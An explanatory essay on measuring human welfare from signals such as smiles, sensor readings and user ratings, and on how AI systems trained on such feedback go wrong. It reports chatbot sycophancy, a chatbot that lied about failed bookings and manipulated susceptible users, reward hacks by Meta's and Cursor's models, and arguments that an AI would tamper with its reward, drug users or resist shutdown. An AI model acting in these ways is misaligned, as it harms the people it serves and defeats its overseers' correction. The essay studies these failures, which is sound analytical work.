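Happiness may be easier to recognise. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. Context matters for a real smile too. Tom may smile at his phone because a video is funny, because it embarrasses him, or because his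 partner has just shown it to him and is watching his face.

Actors' poses may also differ from spontaneous expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others can tell what they feel, and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Studies have traditionally used posed faces. A recogniser trained on viewers' labels for these faces may learn what people think happiness looks like rather than when people are happy.

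Facial expressions predict the average feelings of a group better than those of an individual. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotionally powerful videos. Viewers' expressions very accurately predicted the average feelings each video evoked, but expressions varied a great deal between individuals, partly because people felt different things. Facial movements had largely the same meanings in all three places, though many expressions were more nuanced in Japan.

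An AI system that pooled a population's expressions could therefore learn which films people find funny without knowing whether Tom is enjoying himself. That would be enough to choose a film to show everyone, but not to apply Hibbard's 2005 rule, which gives priority to the least happy person and so requires the system to identify them. Cultural differences could also bias the totals. If a recogniser registered subtle smiles as weak ones, it would give less weight to the happiness of people in places where subtle smiles are common.

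### Heart rates and other sensor readings

Wearable sensors can record heart rate, sweating, skin temperature and movement all day, but the same reading can have many causes. Tom's heart may beat faster because a video excites or frightens him, or because he has just climbed the stairs. Siegel and colleagues pooled 202 laboratory studies of bodily responses to emotion in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018). They found that emotions did affect the body, but the effects varied so much within each emotion, and overlapped so much between emotions, that no emotion had a consistent bodily pattern.

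Sensors do better at telling a few very different states apart. In *Introducing WESAD* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues fitted 15 people with chest and wrist sensors. The participants sat quietly, watched funny clips, and did stressful tasks, including public speaking and mental arithmetic. Programs distinguished stress from the other two states with up to 93% accuracy, and all three from one another with up to 80%. Telling states apart is harder in ordinary life, because people walk about, drink coffee and feel several things at once.

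A program that infers feelings from sensor data also needs examples already labelled with the feeling. These labels usually come from what people report or from what the experimenter did to them. So the program can estimate what someone would have said about their mood when nobody asked, but it can't easily show that their reports are wrong. Using a heart rate monitor requires no theory of emotion when the heart rate itself matters, as resting heart rate does to someone who wants to get fitter.

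### Two selves and one session

Developers of apps and websites learn what users want mostly from what users do. They commonly assume *revealed preference*, meaning that people's choices show what they want, so a person who watches more videos must be getting more out of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

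One mathematical model treats each user as having an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead.

1. After each item, there is a probability p that it has appealed to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".
2. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.
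3. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more.
4. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.

The average results of a visit are:

items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items the user watches afterwards only because the impulsive self keeps going. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the benefit would be negative.

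Suppose each video is worth 2 to Tom's reflective self, his time is worth 1 per video, and q is 0.8. The app's designers try out increasingly moreish videos:

| Chance that the impulsive self carries on | Average videos per visit | Average net benefit to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |
| 85% | None, because Tom deletes the app | 0 |

Tom's visits are longest when he gains nothing from them. The designers see steady improvement until he suddenly leaves. They could also have reached eight videos per visit by showing videos that held his real interest for longer, with q at 0.875 and p at zero. His benefit would then have been 8 instead of 2. The designers cannot tell these two cases apart from the length of the visit, because it is the same in both.

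Making people want to watch more is not always bad, since gripping videos may also be better ones. If the value of each video rose steadily from 2 to 3 as p went from 0% to 100%, Tom would benefit most when p was about 55%. His visits would be longest when p was about 90%, but he would again gain nothing.

The company in this model wants only to benefit its users, so the harm comes from its assumption about choice and would remain even if the company gave up advertising. But the model itself assumes that the reflective self is right. Tom's regret could come from a strict upbringing, and a hedonist might say that four hours of laughter were worth a tired morning. The model also assumes that people judge correctly whether a visit will be worthwhile. If Tom always expects to stop after half an hour, he may keep coming back to an app that makes his life worse.

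### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm learned from people's behaviour with what they said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm for Twitter, now called X, chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage with them. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet.

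The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers about the newest tweets varied. Social scientists often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Question about the tweet | The algorithm's choices compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| How angry was its author? | +0.47 |
| Was it hostile to political opponents? | +0.24 |
| How partisan was it? | +0.24 |
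| How angry did it make you? | +0.27 |
| How happy did it make you? | +0.12 |
| How do you now feel about the other political side? | −0.17 |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The measures conflict on whether the algorithm served its users well. Twitter's experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site, so it did well when judged by what people chose to do. It left readers both happier and angrier. When asked, they liked the tweets it selected only slightly better overall than the newest tweets, and they liked its political tweets less than the newest political ones.

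The researchers then took the 20 or so tweets each person had seen and picked the ten they most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Even when people stop to think, they may partly want a one-sided view of politics, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that asking people will remove their biases.

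Milli and colleagues improved on this by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a reader rated two equally. That version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it also added a standard that didn't come from the readers' answers. The study was limited because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which the algorithm had picked, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

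### The update that users liked

A rating at least lets people say what they think, but it can also mislead. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model flattered people too much, and the next day it began restoring the old version. Researchers call this habit of pleasing people by agreeing with them *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

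OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI has still found the thumbs data often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The company had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. All of these results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' signals, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial used the same kind of approval as the training, so it was unlikely to detect a model that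 had become too good at winning approval.

### Why flattery earns good ratings

Later experiments tested whether people prefer a flattering chatbot and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 widely used models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

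Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those with the supportive chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some people described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". In a separate experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence.

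These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the ratings could partly reflect a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation, found it more helpful, and felt increasingly understood. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory.

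In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose which chatbot to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. The ratings and choices seem to have accurately reflected how pleasant the conversations were, but a developer would be wrong to treat them as a measure of how good the advice was.

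Developers can also reach different conclusions about the same chatbots depending on which signal they measure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and a strongly flattering one 4.47. But people exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 per discussion) as with the flattering one (3.28).

Flattery is more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found it in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures from 2026 quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Users have few ways to find out that an answer on these subjects was wrong, so their ratings are likely to depend more on how the answer made them feel.

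### Ratings of conversations that may weaken people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for similar effects in ordinary use. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing messages to a partner that the user sent word for word. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

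To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The finding does not show that people liked these conversations because of the risk. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Some users may also have good reasons to let a chatbot decide for them. Still, if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

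Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to overstep, and used the reward model to select among 32 answers to each. This barely changed the share of risky answers. Combining users' approval with other aims may therefore remove most of the incentive to give such answers, though in this test it did not make them much rarer.

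### Being content with little

In the examples so far, someone could notice the problem. Tom regretted his evening, and the Twitter users rated the algorithm's political tweets below the newest ones. But people can also come to want no more than they can get. Philosophers call the result *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changes without its noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want less and from changing one's mind after trying the alternatives.

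The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes satisfaction a poor guide to how badly off people are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows did, though widows were particularly deprived. A system that sent doctors to whoever reported the worst health would have sent nearly all of them to the men. Hibbard's extra weight on unhappiness would not have helped, because so few widows reported anything wrong.

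Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry region of southern India were malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water, but did not seem to feel that anything was wrong. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to protest and demand better services. A system that aimed at satisfaction would have counted the programme as a failure, at least until the new water supply arrived.

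The same could happen to Tom. After some years of these evenings, he may have lost touch with his friends and stopped expecting to feel rested. He would then wake up with no regrets. His laughter, his choices, his five-star ratings and his considered opinion would all suggest that his life is going well, when it may not be.

The obvious danger in this argument is condescension. Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) discusses disabled people who say they are happy as they are. Other people often attribute this to adaptation, but they may themselves be wrong about what life with a disability is like. A contented person who has adapted to deprivation can give the same signals as one whose life is going well. To tell them apart, somebody needs a standard from outside the signals, based on a view about what people ought to have. Nussbaum offers a list of basic capabilities,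 such as being able to live in good health and take part in politics. Sen preferred to leave the choice of such a list to public debate.

### Asking later, asking for reflection and combining signals

The simplest remedy for Tom's five stars is to ask him again the next morning. OpenAI proposed something similar after the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking later catches mistakes that people have discovered by then.

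In the study of Claude's ratings, some users regretted sending a message that the chatbot had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way got a thumbs-up much less often than average. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got a thumbs-up more often than average, and most of these users went on believing it. They would probably have given the same answer a month later. If people adapt to their situation over time, they may also report less dissatisfaction when asked later.

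The question also has to cover the effects that matter. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the flattering chatbot highly, and the possible harm appeared only when the researchers asked about the rest of their social lives. Delayed feedback is also harder to learn from, because a single regretful answer about 200 videos does not show which ones caused the regret.

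Asking people to reflect helps correct for impulse. It would separate the videos Tom wants to see from those he fails to turn off, and on Twitter it reduced the amount of anger. But reflection does not give people facts they lack, and the readers' preference for their own political side suggests that some prejudices survive it. People may also reflect by talking to a chatbot that agrees with them.

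Combining signals makes better use of answers that are slow or scarce. Suppose the app asks Tom about 20 of his evenings the morning after. He regrets one in ten of the evenings when he stopped before eleven, and six in ten of those when he stopped after midnight. The app can then estimate his regret on other evenings from the time he stopped. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using small amounts of extra data in this way to find out which kinds of content people are glad to have seen. Silver and Sutton's assistant likewise uses occasional reports of satisfaction to adjust how it uses sensor readings.

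Combining signals corrects errors that affect only some of them, but not errors they all share. Before the GPT-4o release, for example, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons and habits all agreed. Even honest signals become harder to interpret once a system can learn to produce the favourable ones. Designers must also decide how much each signal counts. If the app treats Tom's regret as decisive, it will send him to bed at ten, but if it adds up his laughter, it will keep him watching. The signals alone cannot determine the right weights, which depend on whether welfare is enjoyment, getting what one wants on reflection, or something else.

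## When the system can change the feedback it is judged by

Suppose engineers reward a machine each time its camera detects a person smiling. The machine could earn rewards by making people happy, as Hibbard hoped, but it could also earn them in at least three ways that leave nobody better off. Each of these needs a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | How the machine gets its reward | What would help |
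|---|---|---|
| It mistakes a look-alike for the signal | It prints pictures of smiling faces, which its recogniser counts as people | A recogniser that classifies things as people would |
| It tampers with the measurement | It plays a recording to the camera, or overwrites the stored reward | Securing the camera and the program |
| It changes the people | It drugs people so that they smile whatever happens | Neither of the above, since real people are smiling and the camera records them correctly |

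*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* further divides tampering into changing the program that computes the reward and changing the information it receives. Similarly, a student who wants a better mark could alter the marking scheme or swap the answer sheet being marked.

A system that takes its aims from a population is in particular danger of changing those people, because they are also part of the world it acts on.

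### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

In 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 design as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognise smiles would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

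Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) objects that this makes two contradictory assumptions, that the machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy and that it cannot tell a tiny drawing from a face. Hibbard wrote to Yudkowsky that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognisers would be more accurate than people and "will certainly not be fooled".

Yudkowsky answered that a system can tell two things apart without classifying them as people would wish. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs that they had held back for testing, then failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy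 days instead of tanks.

Training a machine on smiles could fail in the same way. Suppose engineers show it smiles labeled good, and frowns, cats and boats labeled bad. These labels fit at least two rules, one that counts only smiling people as good and one that counts anything shaped like a smile. The examples can't settle which rule the machine learns, because none of them is a molecular smiley face. A weak machine could not make one, so nobody would have had a reason to label it. Yudkowsky thinks a larger network would not help, because the missing information is about what people want.

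Hibbard replied that he no longer supported a fixed recogniser, though he was not sure one would inevitably lead to disaster. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does and keeps relearning as people change. Yudkowsky thought this version had the same flaw, because a machine that learned from people's agreement could manufacture things that resembled people agreeing.

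Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile recogniser would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it would seem to work, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and make copies of those faces.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted to a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky had first alleged. He wrote that the machine would modify people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". The error affected his 2004 and 2008 designs as well as the original. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, but called it moot because he had found a real fault, and said that a newer paper replaced all three designs.

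Hibbard's confidence in recognisers looks more reasonable now than it did in 2006. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing and pictures would rarely mistake a microscopic drawing for a happy person. But Yudkowsky worried about cases that nobody has labelled, and a system that searches for high rewards tends to find them. Hibbard's admission also comes close to Yudkowsky's second argument, in which the machine recognises smiles correctly and changes the people. Hibbard credited the insight to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, though.

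### The general argument

Dewey argued in 2011 that a reinforcement learning system aims at reward, while people want what the reward was meant to encourage, and that a sufficiently capable system will work against people wherever the two differ.

Cohen and colleagues explain how the system would learn the difference. Suppose an AI runs a city's services. Each day the city surveys its residents, stores their average satisfaction in a file as a number from 0 to 1, and sends the AI that number as its reward. The argument goes roughly as follows.

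1. The AI forms hypotheses about what produces its reward, and does so at least as well as a person would.
2. Two of these hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward may depend on how satisfied the residents are, or on the number in the file.
3. Good service raises both, so ordinary work cannot separate the hypotheses. Changing the file without helping anyone would.
4. An AI that plans far enough ahead will find this test worth its cost.
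5. The test supports the second hypothesis, because the AI's reward is whatever number arrives.
6. The AI then has a reason to keep control of the file and to stop people from restoring it.

Step 4 depends on the numbers. Suppose the AI normally earns 0.8 a day and thinks there is a 10% chance that only the file matters. If it spends a day changing the file instead of working, it earns 1 if only the file matters and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.1. This test loses it 0.7 on average. But if only the file matters, the AI can earn an extra 0.2 every day from then on. Allowing for the 10% chance, that gain averages 0.02 a day, which makes up the loss in 35 days. The calculation leaves out the risk that someone catches the AI, which would give it a reason to wait until it was harder to stop.

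In step 6, the broken measurement becomes a danger to people. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced system of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. This step requires an AI that could win that competition, and Cohen does not expect a system with only human-level abilities to be able to.

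The argument might not apply to several designs. An AI that planned only 30 days ahead would leave the file alone in the example above. Cohen and colleagues also consider systems that imitate people, systems that avoid risk, and inverse reinforcement learning, but they have serious concerns about all of these approaches.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Some researchers reject the starting point, arguing that in most training methods, reward just makes whatever the system did beforehand more likely. Suppose a robot gets a reward for each toy it puts away. Training strengthens the habits that lead to tidy rooms. The robot may later learn that a button in the next room sends the reward, but it has never pressed that button, so training has given it no inclination to do so. Similarly, many people avoid a drug that they know would feel extremely good because they do not want to become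 addicts.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) answers that some tasks can be done well only by looking for reward. If developers keep giving a system unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it must use its first attempts to find out what produces points. A system that learns this strategy for games has a reason to consider it elsewhere. Cohen also doubts the comparison with people, because they are born with drives that do not come from reinforcement.

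The objection does show that a reinforcement learning system does not necessarily aim at reward. Experiments are needed to find out what a particular system aims at. In the tests on OpenAI's o3 described earlier, the model's beliefs about its grader affected its behaviour more in the later stages of training, which suggests that Cohen's worry is at least partly right for some systems.

The objection is also less reassuring than it seems, because if reward does not fix a system's aim, developers cannot rely on it to install the aim they chose. A system can also learn to influence people without planning to. If it happens to flatter a user and gets a better rating, training makes it more likely to flatter again, just as training makes the robot more likely to tidy.

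### Silver and Sutton's assistant

Silver and Sutton's assistant would work from measured results such as step counts and exam marks, and users' satisfaction would correct how it combines them. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning systems safe aims, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a powerful system could defeat both the measurements and the users' corrections.

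At the lower level, an assistant rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it were rewarded for sleep, it could drug the user. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. A sufficiently powerful assistant might also force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching it off.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers such worries by repeating the paper's paperclip argument that a system which understood people's signals of happiness and distress would change course. He adds that he does not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes responds that the system could also get more happiness signals by forcing people to give them, or by modifying people to give them more readily.

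In the two-level design, the user's feedback can change the weights on the measured results, but this does not solve the problem. Byrnes imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit", because every setting leads to dangerous behaviour if a powerful system maximises it. In the fitness example, no combination of weights rewards fitness itself. If the assistant fakes steps, the user's complaints can reduce the weight on steps, but the assistant will then concentrate on sleep, which it can produce with drugs. If the weight on sleep is also reduced, only resting heart rate is left, and drugs can lower that too.

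Byrnes argues that making the user's feedback the overall objective, as Silver and Sutton's footnote allows, does not help either, because the system can obtain favorable feedback by force or by exploiting how the designers measure it.

Users could still correct the system for as long as it let them. Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix a misbehaving system by switching it off, changing the reward and trying again, and expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when a system can anticipate the correction and plan around it, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. The system might then behave well until its developers could no longer stop it. Limiting it to short-term goals would reduce this danger, but also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main advantage of their approach.

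Byrnes's argument is strongest against the claim that user feedback is enough to make the design safe. It is weaker as a prediction, because it depends on assuming that every available reward would be dangerous and that the system would pursue its reward single-mindedly. Byrnes says this is not true of today's language models, which pick up much of their behaviour from human writing.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. He thinks more generally that people worry too much about controlling AI. In a 2023 discussion summarised in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy one day. In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that some of those who stoke it benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton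 does not explain in either argument how the two-level design would prevent a system from manipulating its users.

### Manipulation that simulated users rewarded

No existing system can reshape a population, but researchers can check whether training on users' feedback leads to manipulation on a smaller scale. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe.

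Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to behave more as it had in the highest-rated conversations and less as it had in the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped improving. They tried four kinds of conversation.

| The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
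|---|---|
| Wants support for a harmful plan | Encourage the plan |
| Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of making it |
| Is undecided about doing something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead, feels good and gives better ratings |
| Asks about politics | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views |

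The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The chatbot's answers varied at random, and training reinforced those that led to higher ratings, so it learned to manipulate users without being told to. The undecided user is the clearest case of the chatbot changing the person who rates it, because it got its ratings by altering what the user did and how they felt afterwards.

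In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the conversations about harmful plans, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible and gave the chatbot notes on each user's past conversations. It learned to encourage the susceptible users and to give everyone else suitable advice. When two users sent the same message and only the notes about their character differed, the chatbot helped one deal with his anger and told the other that his family and staff were to blame.

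In a service with 100 million users, 2% would be two million people. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. A system that learned each person's wants from their own signals would lose that protection.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no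 change in the harmful chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

The study had no real users, partly because such an experiment would be unethical, so it cannot show how often people reward manipulation. But the result about targeting means that harm can occur even if most people don't reward it. If a few users reliably reward harmful answers and the system can recognise them, training on ratings rewards it for giving harmful answers to those users in particular.

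### Love reactions on Meta's chatbot

Companies have already trained models on real users' reactions, and training on thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the "love" reaction, a heart that people can add to a message from Meta's chatbot. They chose it because it was clearly positive, common enough to train on, and correlated with long-term use. People who gave love reactions were more likely to be using the chatbot one to two weeks after they first tried it, and this correlation was stronger than for a thumbs-up.

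Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. It predicted well for whole chatbots, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions between its average score and changes in how often real users sent hearts. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users seldom send hearts for them.

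The researchers therefore combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on love | Increase in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is smaller than it sounds because hearts were rare. They rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. Most of the visible change was the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

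The chatbot's reward hack was to say goodbye. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on love sometimes tried to end conversations that had barely begun, and said goodbye again each time the user replied. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The goodbyes resemble Yudkowsky's story about the tanks. Goodbyes coincided with affection in the chatbot's examples, as clouds coincided with tanks in his, and the chatbot learned to produce goodbyes.

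Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the lower weight. The repeated goodbyes disappeared, though "bye" was still almost three times as common as before. They suggest that in future the chatbot might get credit for love only when an answer is also very helpful. They say that completely removing this kind of hack is still an open problem.

### Cursor's argument that users expose cheating

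Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, also trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests that it has not become worse, and releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in their code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded about 10% faster.

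Composer found at least two ways to cheat. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a correctly formed request to another program. Cursor had been excluding any example with a malformed request from training, so Composer learned to avoid bad marks by deliberately sending one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed requests as failures.

The second hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Asking is sometimes right, and is often the best move in an assistance game, but this reward gave Composer no incentive to stop. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

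Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely with live users but harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their code to work, so each attempted hack reveals a fault in the training system. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want.

Their own examples give this only limited support. Cursor says it caught the second hack by monitoring how often the model edited code, which engineers could have done without any complaints from users. Programmers are also unusually good judges of the help they receive, because they can run the code, and their reactions usually reach Composer within an hour. But someone who wants encouragement for a bad plan may never discover that the chatbot's advice was poor, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments the most satisfied users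 were among those the chatbot harmed. Live users can expose cheating when they notice it, object to it, and respond in a way that the system records.

### When feedback as evidence resists influence

In theory, a system that treats feedback as evidence has no reason to inflate it, because doing so does not give people more of what they want. For example, such an assistant would have no reason to influence a user into approving of something that is bad for them instead of helping them honestly.

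| Action | Signal | Real value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 1 | 1 |
| Influence | 1.2 | −1 |

An assistant whose objective is the signal will choose influence. One that aims at the real value has to decide what a signal of 1.2 means. The user may have benefited, in which case influence is worth 1.2, or the influence alone may have produced the signal, in which case it is worth −1. If the assistant gives the first explanation a probability p, then:

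expected value of influence = 1.2 × p − 1 × (1 − p)

Influence is worth more than the 1 point from honest help only if p is above about 91%. An assistant that starts with p at 10% values influence at −0.78, so it refuses.

Whether the system keeps refusing to influence users depends on its feedback model. Suppose it influences a few users by accident and sees a signal of 1.2 each time. It should then estimate how likely that signal would be if the user had not benefited.

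| How often the assistant thinks influence would produce 1.2 without any benefit | p after one signal | p after seven signals | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, which is correct | 10% | 10% | Refuses |
| Half the time | 18% | 93% | Influences |
| Never | 100% | 100% | Influences |

The assistant in the first row knows that influence produces high signals whether or not people benefit, so it doesn't treat those signals as evidence of benefit. The other two also aim at the user's good, but they mistake the effects of their own behaviour for evidence about it. Like the heating system that misread habit, they become more confident with every repetition. To refuse influence reliably, a system therefore needs to know which of its actions can produce a signal without the benefit.

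*Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* proposes a method that doesn't need a list of such actions. The system learns what is valuable from rewards, and a constraint based on its own beliefs limits what it may do. In the example, such a constraint could forbid any action for which the assistant expects the signal to be much higher than the value. This would rule out influence, which has an expected signal of 1.2 and an expected value of −0.78, but not if the assistant wrongly believed that influence was good for people.

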